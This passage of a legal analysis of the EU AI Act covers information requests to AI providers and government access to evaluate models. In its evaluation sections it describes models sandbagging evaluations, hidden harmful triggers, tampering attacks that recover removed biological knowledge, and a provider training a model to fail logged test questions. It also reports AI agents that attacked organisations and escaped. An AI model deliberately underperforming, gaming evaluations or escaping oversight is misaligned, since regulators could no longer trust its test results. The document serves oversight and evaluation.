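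The most important topic was the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' frameworks, which allow a company to advance a model's capabilities because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model. The Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Code does not state this position, so a company that was not at the meeting could have written a broader clause into its framework without knowing that the Office would object.

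Members can learn how the Office interprets the Code and raise problems before they become formal disputes. The Office hears about practical difficulties that a written report might leave out. Non-signatories can later read a published summary of the meetings, but a few paragraphs are much less useful than asking the Office a question.

The Commission publishes some of its guidance for everyone, including its October 2026 report on risk responsibilities. The report interprets the Code's commitment on responsibilities as lawyers interpret legislation, by looking at its wording, context and purpose. It also applies general principles of EU law, such as proportionality. Signatories may therefore have to read the Code closely, because the Office might interpret it strictly even though it is voluntary.

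### What signing does not change

The Code's list of objectives states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission could still find a company in breach even if it followed every measure. Such a finding would be awkward for the Commission, which has assessed the Code as adequate, so signatories that follow the Code closely probably face little risk.

The Guidelines reserve the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, which may not arrive until August 2027 or later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Some commentators have overstated the protection the Code gives. For example, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code carries a presumption of conformity.

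The Commission's powers still apply to signatories. In November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The Office has sources of information besides the providers. Companies that build on a model can lodge a formal complaint against its provider under Article 89, and Mätzler notes that the Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. A credible tip from an employee could lead the Office to question a signatory even if it had filed every report on time.

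### How the three groups compare

Partial signatories are the hardest to classify. xAI, which has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, must send the same frameworks and Model Reports as a full signatory with a systemic-risk model. These include some of the information covered by the Transparency chapter, such as a general description of the model's architecture and training data. The Office therefore probably knows least about how xAI handles copyright.

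The table compares the three groups for providers of systemic-risk models. "Law" marks what the Act sets out, and "Guidelines" marks what the Commission has said it expects or may do. "Inferred" marks conclusions that follow from these texts but appear in neither.

| | Signatory | Partial signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reporting | Proactive reports under the Code (Guidelines) | Code reports for signed chapters, own account of measures for the rest (Inferred) | Proactive reports and an account of its own measures, with no set schedule (Guidelines) |
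| Burden of explanation | May rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance (Law) | Loses the benefit of the Code for unsigned chapters (Guidelines) | Must demonstrate alternative adequate means, which the Commission assesses (Law) |
| Likely requests | Fewer, mainly about adherence to the Code (Inferred) | More about the subjects of unsigned chapters (Inferred) | Possibly a larger number (Guidelines) |
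| Evaluation access | Commission may demand it (Law) | Commission may demand it (Law) | Commission may demand it (Law), possibly more often (Guidelines) |
| Fines | Same maximum (Law); Code commitments may reduce the amount (Guidelines) | Same maximum (Law); reduction only for commitments in signed chapters (Inferred) | Same maximum (Law); no reduction for Code commitments (Inferred) |

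## Requests for information and their legal limits

The extra requests for information mentioned in paragraph 95 of the Guidelines would be made under Article 91 of the Act, which does not mention the Code. How many of these requests a non-signatory has to accept depends mostly on what "necessary" means in that article.

### Article 91 step by step

According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation that the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, as well as "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. For Larkfield, the record that its engineers keep on an internal site is documentation. An explanation of how its data brokers detected reservations of rights would be additional information.

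As worded, the necessity condition applies only to the additional information. A provider therefore has few grounds to refuse a request for the documentation, which Article 53 requires it to keep for such requests.

The Commission can send Article 91 requests only to the provider of the model. In competition cases it can also question third parties, as Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's cement judgments* (2016) explains. The AI Office therefore cannot use Article 91 to question Larkfield's brokers. It has to ask Larkfield, which may have no contractual right to the information.

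Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, but the provider has no right to one. A dialogue could help the provider narrow the request. But under the Implementing Regulation, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the European Commission can impose a fine. A request for information also restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. A non-signatory that receives more requests may therefore remain exposed to a fine for longer.

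The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request for information but cannot send one itself. It must give the Commission a "duly substantiated" reason, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks. The Commission may decline even when these conditions are met.

Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 sets no minimum deadline. The Implementing Regulation's stated scope leaves out Article 91, but its rule on deadlines covers any time limit the Commission sets under the Act. A provider can therefore ask for an extension, as long as it gives reasons and asks before the deadline passes.

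The provider or its representative in the Union must supply the information. Lawyers may answer for a client, but the client remains fully responsible for mistakes and omissions.

### Other ways the AI Office obtains information

| Channel | What it concerns | Must the company respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Any general-purpose model | No, the talks are informal |
| Structured dialogue | A model about which the Office may send a formal request | Article 91 states no duty to take part, but providers have a general duty to cooperate |
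| Reports under the Code | Models of signatories | The company has committed to reporting, without waiting for a request |
| Request under Article 91 | Any general-purpose model | Yes, on the better reading |
| Simple request under Article 75a | Certain AI systems | No, but a voluntary answer must be correct and not misleading |
| Decision under Article 75a | Certain AI systems | Yes |

The last two rows are new. Since the amendments of July 2026, the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Larkfield's chatbot is an AI system built on the company's own model, so Larkfield could receive one request about the model under Article 91 and another about the chatbot under Article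 75a.

The Office has stronger powers over systems than over models. For systems, it can enter a company's premises in the Union, copy records and question staff (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75a*). The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that the Act gave the Commission no direct power to inspect premises or conduct interviews when it supervises models. The amendments did not change Article 91, so written requests matter more for models than in areas where the Commission can also search offices.

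National authorities cannot use Article 91 themselves. If an authority investigating a high-risk system cannot obtain information about the model inside it, the authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request. Within 30 days, the Office must pass on whatever information it considers relevant.

### Can a provider ignore a "simple request"?

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first requests to model providers under the title "Simple request for information". Regulation 1/2003, which governs procedure in EU competition cases, allows the Commission to seek information "by simple request or by decision". A company must answer only if the Commission requests the information by decision.

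Article 91 mentions neither simple requests nor decisions, and it states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an Article 91 request. That fine would make little sense if providers were free not to answer.

Article 75a supports the same conclusion. When the AI Office sends a simple request about a system, it must tell the company that it has no obligation to answer, and it can warn of fines only for incorrect or misleading information. When it requests the information by decision, it must also warn of fines for *incomplete* information. The warning required by Article 91 also covers incomplete information, so it matches the wording for decisions. In 2026 the legislature added this distinction between simple requests and decisions for systems but not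 for models.

A provider could argue, however, that it has to supply information only after the Commission adopts a decision, and that a letter headed "Simple request" is not one. For a binding request, both Article 75a and Regulation 1/2003 require the Commission to adopt a decision and to tell the company that it can go to court. Article 91 requires neither. The Implementing Regulation provides for a decision when the Commission demands evaluation access, even though Article 92, like Article 91, does not use the word "decision". The provider could argue that information requests should be treated the same way.

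That argument is probably too weak to justify silence. EU courts look at the substance of a measure rather than its title, and under Articles 91 and 101, the duty comes from the request itself. The Commission can also ask voluntary questions, and it could hardly fine a provider for ignoring a letter that said no answer was required. But a letter that cites Article 91 and warns of fines probably does require an answer, whatever its title.

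Lawyers have described the requests differently. A law-firm article on Mondaq calls them formal and legally binding, and mentions simple requests, which may go unanswered, only in connection with AI systems. Mätzler also calls them formal, but writes that the request was "not as simple as the title may suggest", which leaves open whether a provider had to answer. The two accounts also differ on the date, which Mätzler gives as 24 August and the Mondaq article as 29 August.

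Whether a request is compulsory also affects whether a provider can challenge it in court, because a company can ask the courts to annul only measures that have binding legal effects. If the Commission maintains that its requests are compulsory, it will have difficulty arguing that providers cannot challenge them.

### What "necessary" means in competition law

No EU court has yet interpreted "necessary" in Article 91. The closest guidance comes from competition law, where the Commission may request "all necessary information" and companies have often argued that it asked for too much.

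The Commission lost the most important of these cases. It inspected cement companies in 2008 and 2009 and sent HeidelbergCement three requests for information. In March 2011 it adopted a decision that required the company to answer a 94-page questionnaire about transactions in twelve Member States over ten years. HeidelbergCement had twelve weeks to answer most of the questions, and the Commission refused its application for an 18-week extension.

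The General Court, which hears such cases first, upheld the decision in 2014, although it criticised the reasons as very general. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held that the Commission must state the purpose of its request precisely enough for the company and the courts to check whether the information is necessary, because necessity can be judged only against that stated purpose. The Commission had referred to restrictions on imports, market-sharing, price coordination and "other" anti-competitive practices in cement "and related" markets. The Court found this too vague, especially for such a long questionnaire, and annulled the decision.

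The Commission can be less specific about its suspicions at the start of an investigation, but here the timing counted against it. Competition Policy International (2016) stresses that the Commission had been investigating for more than two years and could have described its suspicions more precisely by then.

Meta had less success when it challenged a request in court. In 2020 the Commission ordered it to hand over all documents handled by three of its managers that contained phrases such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023). The Commission warned that failure to comply could cost Meta €8 million a day. Meta called the request a "fishing expedition" and argued that such common phrases would inevitably catch many irrelevant documents, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU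 General Court rules on protection of private data in competition investigations* (2023).

The General Court dismissed Meta's action in 2023. According to lecture slides on the case by Alessi (2026), the test is whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it determine whether the suspected infringement had taken place. Meta appealed, and in February 2026 an Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026) reports his view that a court cannot assess necessity on "purely quantitative criteria". The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled yet.

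The two cases are compatible because HeidelbergCement could not tell what its answers were for, whereas the General Court could see how Meta's documents might help the investigation, even though many would be irrelevant. A vague purpose is therefore a better ground for challenging a request than a large number of documents.

*HeidelbergCement* shows that the duty to give precise reasons is an effective limit on the Commission's powers in competition cases. Orrick took a bleaker view of the case law, writing that the only limits are fundamental rights, including the confidentiality of legal advice. Orrick is right that requests can be a heavy burden. It warns that in practice they can cover hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts.

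### What carries over to the AI Act

The requirement of a precise purpose very probably applies to requests under Article 91 too. Article 91 uses almost the same words as Regulation 1/2003 to require the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of a request, and the EU treaties require reasons for all binding measures. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires a request for evaluation access to state its "purpose and reasons", while Article 91 mentions only the purpose, but this difference matters less because of the general duty to give reasons.

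In a competition case, the Commission must identify the infringement it suspects. Article 91 does not require a suspicion, because the Commission may need information to *assess compliance* by a company it does not suspect of anything. A court would probably ask instead which duty the Commission wanted to check. "To assess compliance with Article 53(1)(c), on copyright policy" would be precise enough for a short list of questions about copyright, but "to assess compliance with the AI Act" would hardly justify a questionnaire of 94 pages.

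This makes Article 91 broader than the competition power in one respect, since the Commission can send routine questions to every provider. Providers' duties are also continuous, so there is always some compliance to assess. But Chapter V lists fairly few duties, and the Commission should be able to link each question to one of them.

The protection for legal advice in competition cases probably applies to information requests to AI providers too. In competition cases, according to Orrick, the Commission cannot collect a company's correspondence with external lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. This protection would be of limited use to an American or Chinese developer that takes most of its advice from lawyers in its own country.

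### How far necessity limits extra requests to non-signatories

Information is necessary only if it fills a gap in what the Commission knows about a provider's compliance, which is also the reason paragraph 95 gives for extra requests. Declining to sign the Code is not enough to make information necessary. Suppose a signatory has described its risk assessments in a Model Report and Larkfield has sent nothing comparable. The Office would need to ask Larkfield for that description, but not the signatory.

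The same reasoning limits the extra requests over time. Once Larkfield has sent a full gap analysis with supporting evidence, the Office would need a new reason to ask about the same material, such as an unclear answer, a serious incident or a change to the model. The logic of *HeidelbergCement* also implies that the Office's requests should become more specific as it learns more, so a general questionnaire is easier to defend in the first year of supervision than in the third.

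Whether a request is necessary also depends on the Act, not the Code. The Office may ask Larkfield who can overrule its head of research, because the answer helps it judge whether the company properly assesses and mitigates systemic risk under Article 55. The Office would struggle to justify demanding to know why Larkfield refused to sign the Code, since no obligation in Article 53 or 55 depends on the reason.

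These limits are modest. If a court applied the test from the *Meta* case, most questions with a clear link to a duty would pass. The number of requests would also be difficult to challenge. Meta's appeal, as summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024), quotes the General Court as holding that "an overall assessment" of necessity was not appropriate. This suggests that a court would examine each request separately. A non-signatory that had received ten necessary requests could not object on grounds of necessity alone that ten was too many.

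A provider that objects to the burden of information requests would have to rely on proportionality, a general principle of EU law that requires, among other things, that the burden of a measure be reasonable in relation to its aim. Repeated questions with short deadlines could breach that principle even if each answer were useful. Small companies have the strongest argument, because a questionnaire that a large developer's legal department could handle might occupy most of their staff.

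### Trade secrets and confidentiality

Many of the most useful answers will contain trade secrets, such as the composition of the training data or the design of a safety filter. A provider cannot refuse to answer for that reason, but Article 78 of the Act controls what the authorities may do with the information they receive. Margoni and King (2026) note that Article 78 protects trade secrets subject to the limits in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which permits some disclosures in the public interest. Article 78 also tells authorities to request only data that they strictly need, to protect it against cyberattacks and to delete it when they no longer need it. A provider that objects to a broad request could cite the strict-need rule alongside Article 91.

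When national authorities investigate a high-risk system, they may receive some of the information a provider has given the AI Office. Article 78's confidentiality rules bind them too. Independent experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must promise to keep what they learn confidential.

Under the Implementing Regulation, a company accused in proceedings that may lead to a fine receives the documents cited in the Commission's preliminary findings, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, but they may not share its contents with the company. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances. If Larkfield's answers ended up in the file of a case against a competitor, the competitor's outside lawyers could probably read them.

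A provider should mark its secrets carefully. The Commission may ask it to identify and justify them document by document, and may treat the information as not confidential if it fails to do so. If the Commission decides to disclose something the provider regards as secret, the provider has one week to object.

The title "Simple request" could also affect who sees a provider's documents. Under the Implementing Regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents agrees that others may see them through access to the file. A provider that believes it has to answer should say so in its reply, so that the Commission cannot later treat the answer as voluntary.

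A request from the Office for personal data, such as records of users' conversations with a chatbot, raises a separate problem. In the *Meta* case, the Commission set up a virtual data room, a controlled procedure for viewing documents with sensitive personal data, but only after Meta had gone to court for interim protection. The Advocate General saw no need for a data room when documents merely mixed ordinary personal data with business information. A model provider whose records include users' medical or political conversations could ask for a data room at the outset.

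### Three requests to Larkfield

In January 2027 the AI Office asks Larkfield for its technical documentation, its copyright policy, the relevant clauses of its contracts with data brokers and the results of any checks on the data they supplied. It cites Article 91, says it wants to assess the company's copyright policy under Article 53, and gives the company four weeks to respond.

This request is clearly lawful. Larkfield is already required to have the documentation and the policy. The other items are necessary because brokers supply 40% of Larkfield's text and the Office cannot otherwise tell whether the policy covers that text. Larkfield can mark the contracts as confidential but cannot withhold them. If it has never checked the brokers' data, it must say so.

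The Office asks for all employees' internal messages since 2022 that contain the word "risk", "safety" or "Europe", "in order to assess compliance with the AI Act".

This request is too broad. Its stated purpose does not identify any duty, so neither Larkfield nor a court could work out why the Office needs messages from, say, the sales department. The common search words would not invalidate the request on their own, as the Meta case shows, but the request to Meta concerned three managers and described a suspicion. Searching for "Europe" would also return discussions about whether to sign the Code. The Office could fix the request by limiting it to the risk committee's messages about one release and stating that it wants to check how Larkfield assessed systemic risk before that release.

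Larkfield has submitted a full gap analysis. The Office replies that, because Larkfield has not signed the Code, it must send the results of all its safety evaluations every month for the next twelve months. The Office says this is to check that the company continues to meet Article 55.

Lawyers could reasonably disagree on this point. The Office can argue that the purpose is precise, that Article 55 applies continuously and that test results clearly help to show compliance. It can also point out that the Implementing Regulation has a rule on sharing information in real time, so the Commission has at least considered continuing access.

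Larkfield can reply that Article 91 covers requests for specified information by a deadline, and that the Office is using it to create a permanent reporting duty that the Act does not contain. The test in the *Meta* case was what the Commission could reasonably suppose at the time of the request, and it is hard to say in January that results from an unchanged model will be necessary in November. The comparison with signatories also helps Larkfield, because the Code asks them for regular updates to Model Reports only every six months.

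Larkfield probably has the better argument about the monthly schedule. Its objection would be much weaker if the Office instead asked for Larkfield's existing results now and sent a new request after each significant change to the model.

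## Access to models for government evaluation

Larkfield could send the AI Office only results from tests it designed and ran itself. If the Commission doubts those results, it can test the model under Article 92. Paragraph 95 of the Guidelines also warns non-signatories about requests for such access. This access is more intrusive than a questionnaire because officials or outside experts may work directly on the model, the company's most valuable asset.

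### Two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks at Union level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Commission could evaluate Larkfield's model on either ground.

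In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, but it does not need permission from the Board's Member States. Requests for information do not require this consultation.

Under the compliance ground, the Office must send a request under Article 91 and find the answers insufficient before it can evaluate a model. The reports that a signatory sends under the Code are not "gathered pursuant to Article 91", because the company sends them unprompted. Read literally, the ground therefore requires the Office to send a formal request even to a signatory.

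This ground is still more likely to apply to a company whose compliance the Office understands less well. A signatory with a systemic-risk model has already sent its Model Report, so a formal request can focus on the few points that remain unclear. Larkfield's first answers have to cover everything, so they are more likely to have gaps. As with requests for information, though, declining to sign is not enough to justify an evaluation.

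Larkfield can make an evaluation on this ground less likely by giving complete answers, and the Office has offered some help. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October 2026 that the Commission had sent companies guidance on external evaluation along with its requests for information, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included Chinese companies. A non-signatory that follows the guidance should produce evidence in a form the Office accepts.

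Testing Larkfield's model cannot show who can overrule its head of research, but it might help fill the gaps about the data brokers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "membership inference", a family of tests that estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data. If the brokers cannot show how they respected reservations of rights, the Office could run such tests on articles from newspapers that had reserved their rights, though the results would be statistical evidence rather than proof.

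The systemic-risk ground depends on the risk, regardless of earlier requests or the provider's conduct. Signing the Code therefore does not affect whether this ground applies, and a company with exemplary reports may still have the most dangerous model on the market.

Before August 2026, the Commission could not require access even to signatories' models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission could now demand access to either model on the systemic-risk ground.

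### Qualified alerts

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must give reasons, but it does not oblige the Office to test the model. The words "in particular" in Article 92 mean that the Office can also investigate a systemic risk without an alert.

The value of these alerts depends on who sits on the panel. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the Member States had insisted on national quotas. Each was to have at least one expert, and 80% of the 60 seats were reserved for people from the EU and four neighbouring countries. Zenner wanted people with direct experience of uncovering models' capabilities from outside the leading companies. Without enough of them,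 the panel would have to rely largely on what companies and foreign institutes publish.

Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October 2026 after AI agents from several developers had attacked outside organisations. On the panel's advice, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In December a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing the replies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). If the Commission finds the replies insufficient, it can test the models under the compliance ground, and it could already test them under the systemic-risk ground.

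### What an access decision can contain

To obtain access, the European Commission adopts a decision under Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation. The decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. It may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which affect how long an evaluation takes. At one answer every ten seconds, a test with 100,000 prompts would take more than eleven days.

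The access may include:

- an application programming interface (API), through which the evaluators' software sends prompts and receives answers;
- "internal access", which the Regulation does not define;
- the source code;
- the model's weights, the parameters that determine how it behaves;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model.

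The access may also include every level that the provider gives its own employees, but "is not limited to" these levels, so it has no fixed upper limit. The main constraint is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

The provider must also make sure that technical or other constraints do not materially impede the evaluation. For example, Larkfield could not give the evaluators an ordinary customer account that blocks all questions about pathogens and stops working after a few hundred prompts.

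CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that access to a model should be a last resort and should preferably be through an API. Article 92 largely supports the first point when the Office wants to assess compliance, since the Office must try information requests before it tests the model. The article sets no such condition for investigations of systemic risk. Proportionality and the strict-need rule in Article 78 still favour the least intrusive method that would work. If the Commission demands a model's weights, it should be able to explain what it could not learn through an API.

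The Office may also ask about the company's internal testing and safeguards in a structured dialogue before it requests access. BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted this step to be compulsory because the company's existing documents might make access unnecessary (BSA, 2026), but the Commission left it optional. Larkfield should accept if invited, since the dialogue lets it supply the kind of evidence that a signatory has already put in its Model Report.

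The time limit in the decision is the deadline for giving access. Neither the Act nor the Regulation specifies how long the evaluation should last. For external evaluations under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outside evaluators of two Claude models had only a week. The paper adds that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Larkfield would want a fixed end date and could ask the Commission to include one in its decision's conditions.

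### What each level of access reveals

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the output. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations and some ability to retrain it. *White-box* access gives full control over those calculations. The Regulation does not use these terms, but most items on its list correspond to one of the three levels.

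| Access | What an evaluator can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| API to the version on sale | Send prompts, read answers | What customers can get the model to do |
| API to internal versions | Switch off filters, use a version without safety training, read the chain of thought | Whether the model fails a task because it refuses or because it lacks the ability |
| System state | Read internal signals and change them during a conversation | Hidden knowledge, signs of deliberate underperformance |
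| Weights | Retrain the model, trace and alter any internal calculation | Suppressed abilities, concealed triggers for harmful behaviour |
| Source code | Read the software that trains, runs and filters the model | Whether the safeguards work as the company describes |
| Hosting infrastructure | Inspect the servers and their settings | Whether customers use the version under test, how well the company protects the weights |
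| Employee-level access | Use the tools that staff use | What an insider could do with the model |

The last three rows go beyond most of the research, which concentrates on the model itself.

The chief weakness of black-box testing is that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour an evaluator finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst the model can do, and finding nothing dangerous shows only that the prompts tried so far did not elicit dangerous behaviour.

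Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing that answer at least once (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 attempts for that one question. With grey-box access, evaluators can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. They can then calculate how likely a given answer is without waiting for it to appear, but they still have to think of the dangerous wording first.

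The version of the model that evaluators receive matters even with black-box access. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a virus, the model may lack the knowledge or may have been trained to decline. Testing a version without safety training helps evaluators tell which is the case. Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, asked the Commission to state explicitly that its powers cover such versions (Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). The Commission did not, but the term "internal access" is broad enough to include them, and refusing to provide one might count as a constraint that impedes the evaluation.

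A harder problem is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. Uuk recalls that METR, a non-profit evaluator, warned that its early tests of OpenAI's o3 model were "not robust to sandbagging". An evaluator with access to the system state can look for internal signs of an answer that the model does not give. Tlaie and Farrell also describe "steering vectors", small changes to the internal signals that shift a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, for example towards caution. Using steering vectors requires the ability to modify the system state as well as inspect it.

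BSA objected to the word "modify" because Article 92 is a power to evaluate, not to intervene. It feared that evaluators might alter a live model, which would be a serious problem for Larkfield's customers. Evaluators can easily avoid this by working on a separate copy. The Commission kept the word and did not require a separate copy, so Larkfield should ask for the decision to include that requirement.

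White-box methods have been the most useful for finding hidden abilities and sandbagging, but the evidence comes from openly available models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluators had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The Commission can demand deeper access than outside evaluators had received by then, but it would have little experience to draw on.

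### Testing a claimed limit on biological knowledge

Suppose Larkfield tells the AI Office that it has removed hazardous biological knowledge from its model. The evaluators use an API to ask the model multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. It scores only slightly above chance. They then try prompts designed to get round its safeguards, and the score barely changes. The Office would probably accept the claim on this evidence.

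Che and colleagues carried out a similar test on a small open model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. They used eight methods to remove biological knowledge from it. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six that altered the model's weights or internal signals. These are the scores for the removal method that worked best overall:

| Version tested | Correct answers |
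|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| After removal | 26% |
| After the best prompt-based attack | 28% |
| After the best attack on weights or internal signals | 66% |

The removal method took away 44 percentage points, of which the prompts recovered two and tampering with the model recovered 40. The researchers found that 16 steps of retraining, a very small amount, could undo state-of-the-art removal methods. If Larkfield's model behaved the same way, evaluators with access to its weights would conclude that the company had suppressed the knowledge but not removed it.

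This would not prove that the model could help someone build a weapon, because a multiple-choice test measures knowledge, not practical skill. The evaluators would also have to rule out having taught the model the answers themselves, since in some of these attacks the researchers retrained it on biology papers. They could check this by giving the same retraining to a comparable model that had never learned the material.

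The meaning of the result also depends on how Larkfield offers its model. Chatbot users cannot retrain it, so the 66% matters most if someone steals the weights or Larkfield starts selling a retraining service. The result also has some bearing on the chatbot. Che and colleagues found that models vulnerable to tampering also tended to be vulnerable to prompt-based attacks, and that retraining usually recovered more than the best prompts did. Retraining can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of what people might achieve with prompts not yet invented. In this example, it would greatly overstate what known prompts can do.

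The Office would therefore have a good reason to demand more than ordinary API access. But the evaluators would not need their own copy of the weights, because they could retrain the model on Larkfield's servers through a controlled connection, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. Requiring Larkfield to hand over the weights would be much harder to justify on these facts.

### Security objections and the replies

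BSA asked the Commission to delete every reference to third-party access to weights. It argued that weights are a prime target for hostile states and criminals, and cited a RAND report that catalogued 38 ways of attacking them. Regulators also expect developers to guard their weights, so a demand to share them would conflict with that expectation. BSA warned that governments with weaker security might copy the EU's example. It also pointed out that the Code does not require signatories to give external evaluators the weights.

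Uuk replied in effect that some systemic risks can't be detected through an API, so without access to the model's weights and infrastructure the Commission could miss the dangers the Act is meant to address. The biology experiment supports his case for deeper access.

Both sides could accept an arrangement in which evaluators can use the weights but cannot take them away. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access: evaluators can run any process on the model without copying its parameters. BSA itself proposed controlled APIs and secure computing environments that keep the weights with the developer. BSA is right that such methods could serve most evaluations, as long as the controlled API also lets evaluators retrain the model and see its internal signals. The Regulation does not guarantee this arrangement but permits it, because the decision sets the conditions of access.

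The arrangement has practical difficulties. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered evaluation on the company's premises the best format, but not yet feasible. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues expect such tools will need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. A small provider like Larkfield might have to build the environment from scratch.

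Companies also have reason to ask how well the Commission would protect what it received. When journalists asked about this in May 2026, a spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details, according to The Decoder. Article 78 binds the Commission to confidentiality rules, but these do not secure its systems against hackers. This concern is strongest if the weights leave the provider's servers and fairly weak otherwise.

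The rule on logging is harder to defend. The European Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record its access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports this because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model to them. If Larkfield recorded the Office's biology questions, it could train the model to fail those questions without losing the rest of its knowledge.

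CCIA Europe responded that Article 55 requires providers to keep systemic-risk models secure, and that they need logs to do so. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may also require logs. BSA added that without logs a provider could not verify that evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose. Charnock and colleagues, who favour deeper access, also list audit trails, which record who connected to a server and what they did, among the safeguards that make it acceptable to share sensitive information with evaluators.

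The words "to the extent necessary" allow a compromise. Larkfield could stop recording the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers but continue to record who connects and how much data leaves its servers. It would then notice if someone copied the weights, without learning what the Office had asked. BSA suggested a similar arrangement, a logging protocol that both sides agree on. If the Commission wanted every log switched off, it would have to explain why this compromise was not enough.

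### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can run an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can select these experts through a procurement procedure or through a public call for expressions of interest, which it may use to keep a standing list. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation requires the European Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, has done earlier evaluations for the Commission, or has had contracts with a provider in at least the past 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The Commission must assess the expert's information security before the appointment, and the expert must commit to maintaining it.

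The Commission must weigh these factors, but most of them do not automatically disqualify an expert. Suppose the Commission appoints an expert who advised one of Larkfield's competitors ten months ago. The contract falls within the 12-month period, so the Commission must consider it, but it may still decide that the expert is independent enough.

Larkfield can object to the expert by submitting "reasoned observations". The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria in the Act. That is a demanding standard for a company that may know little about the expert's finances. The rule refers to experts the Commission has already appointed, and it does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. It also cites paragraph 4 of Article 3 for the observations instead of paragraph 5,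 but this drafting error is unlikely to matter.

CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments from the scientific panel, arguing that the Act does not give the panel the task of evaluating models. This argument fails because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. The association's concern about impartiality is more persuasive. The Regulation does not forbid a panel member from supporting an alert about Larkfield's model and then being appointed to test whether the alert was right. The Commission could avoid this problem by choosing members who had no part in the alert.

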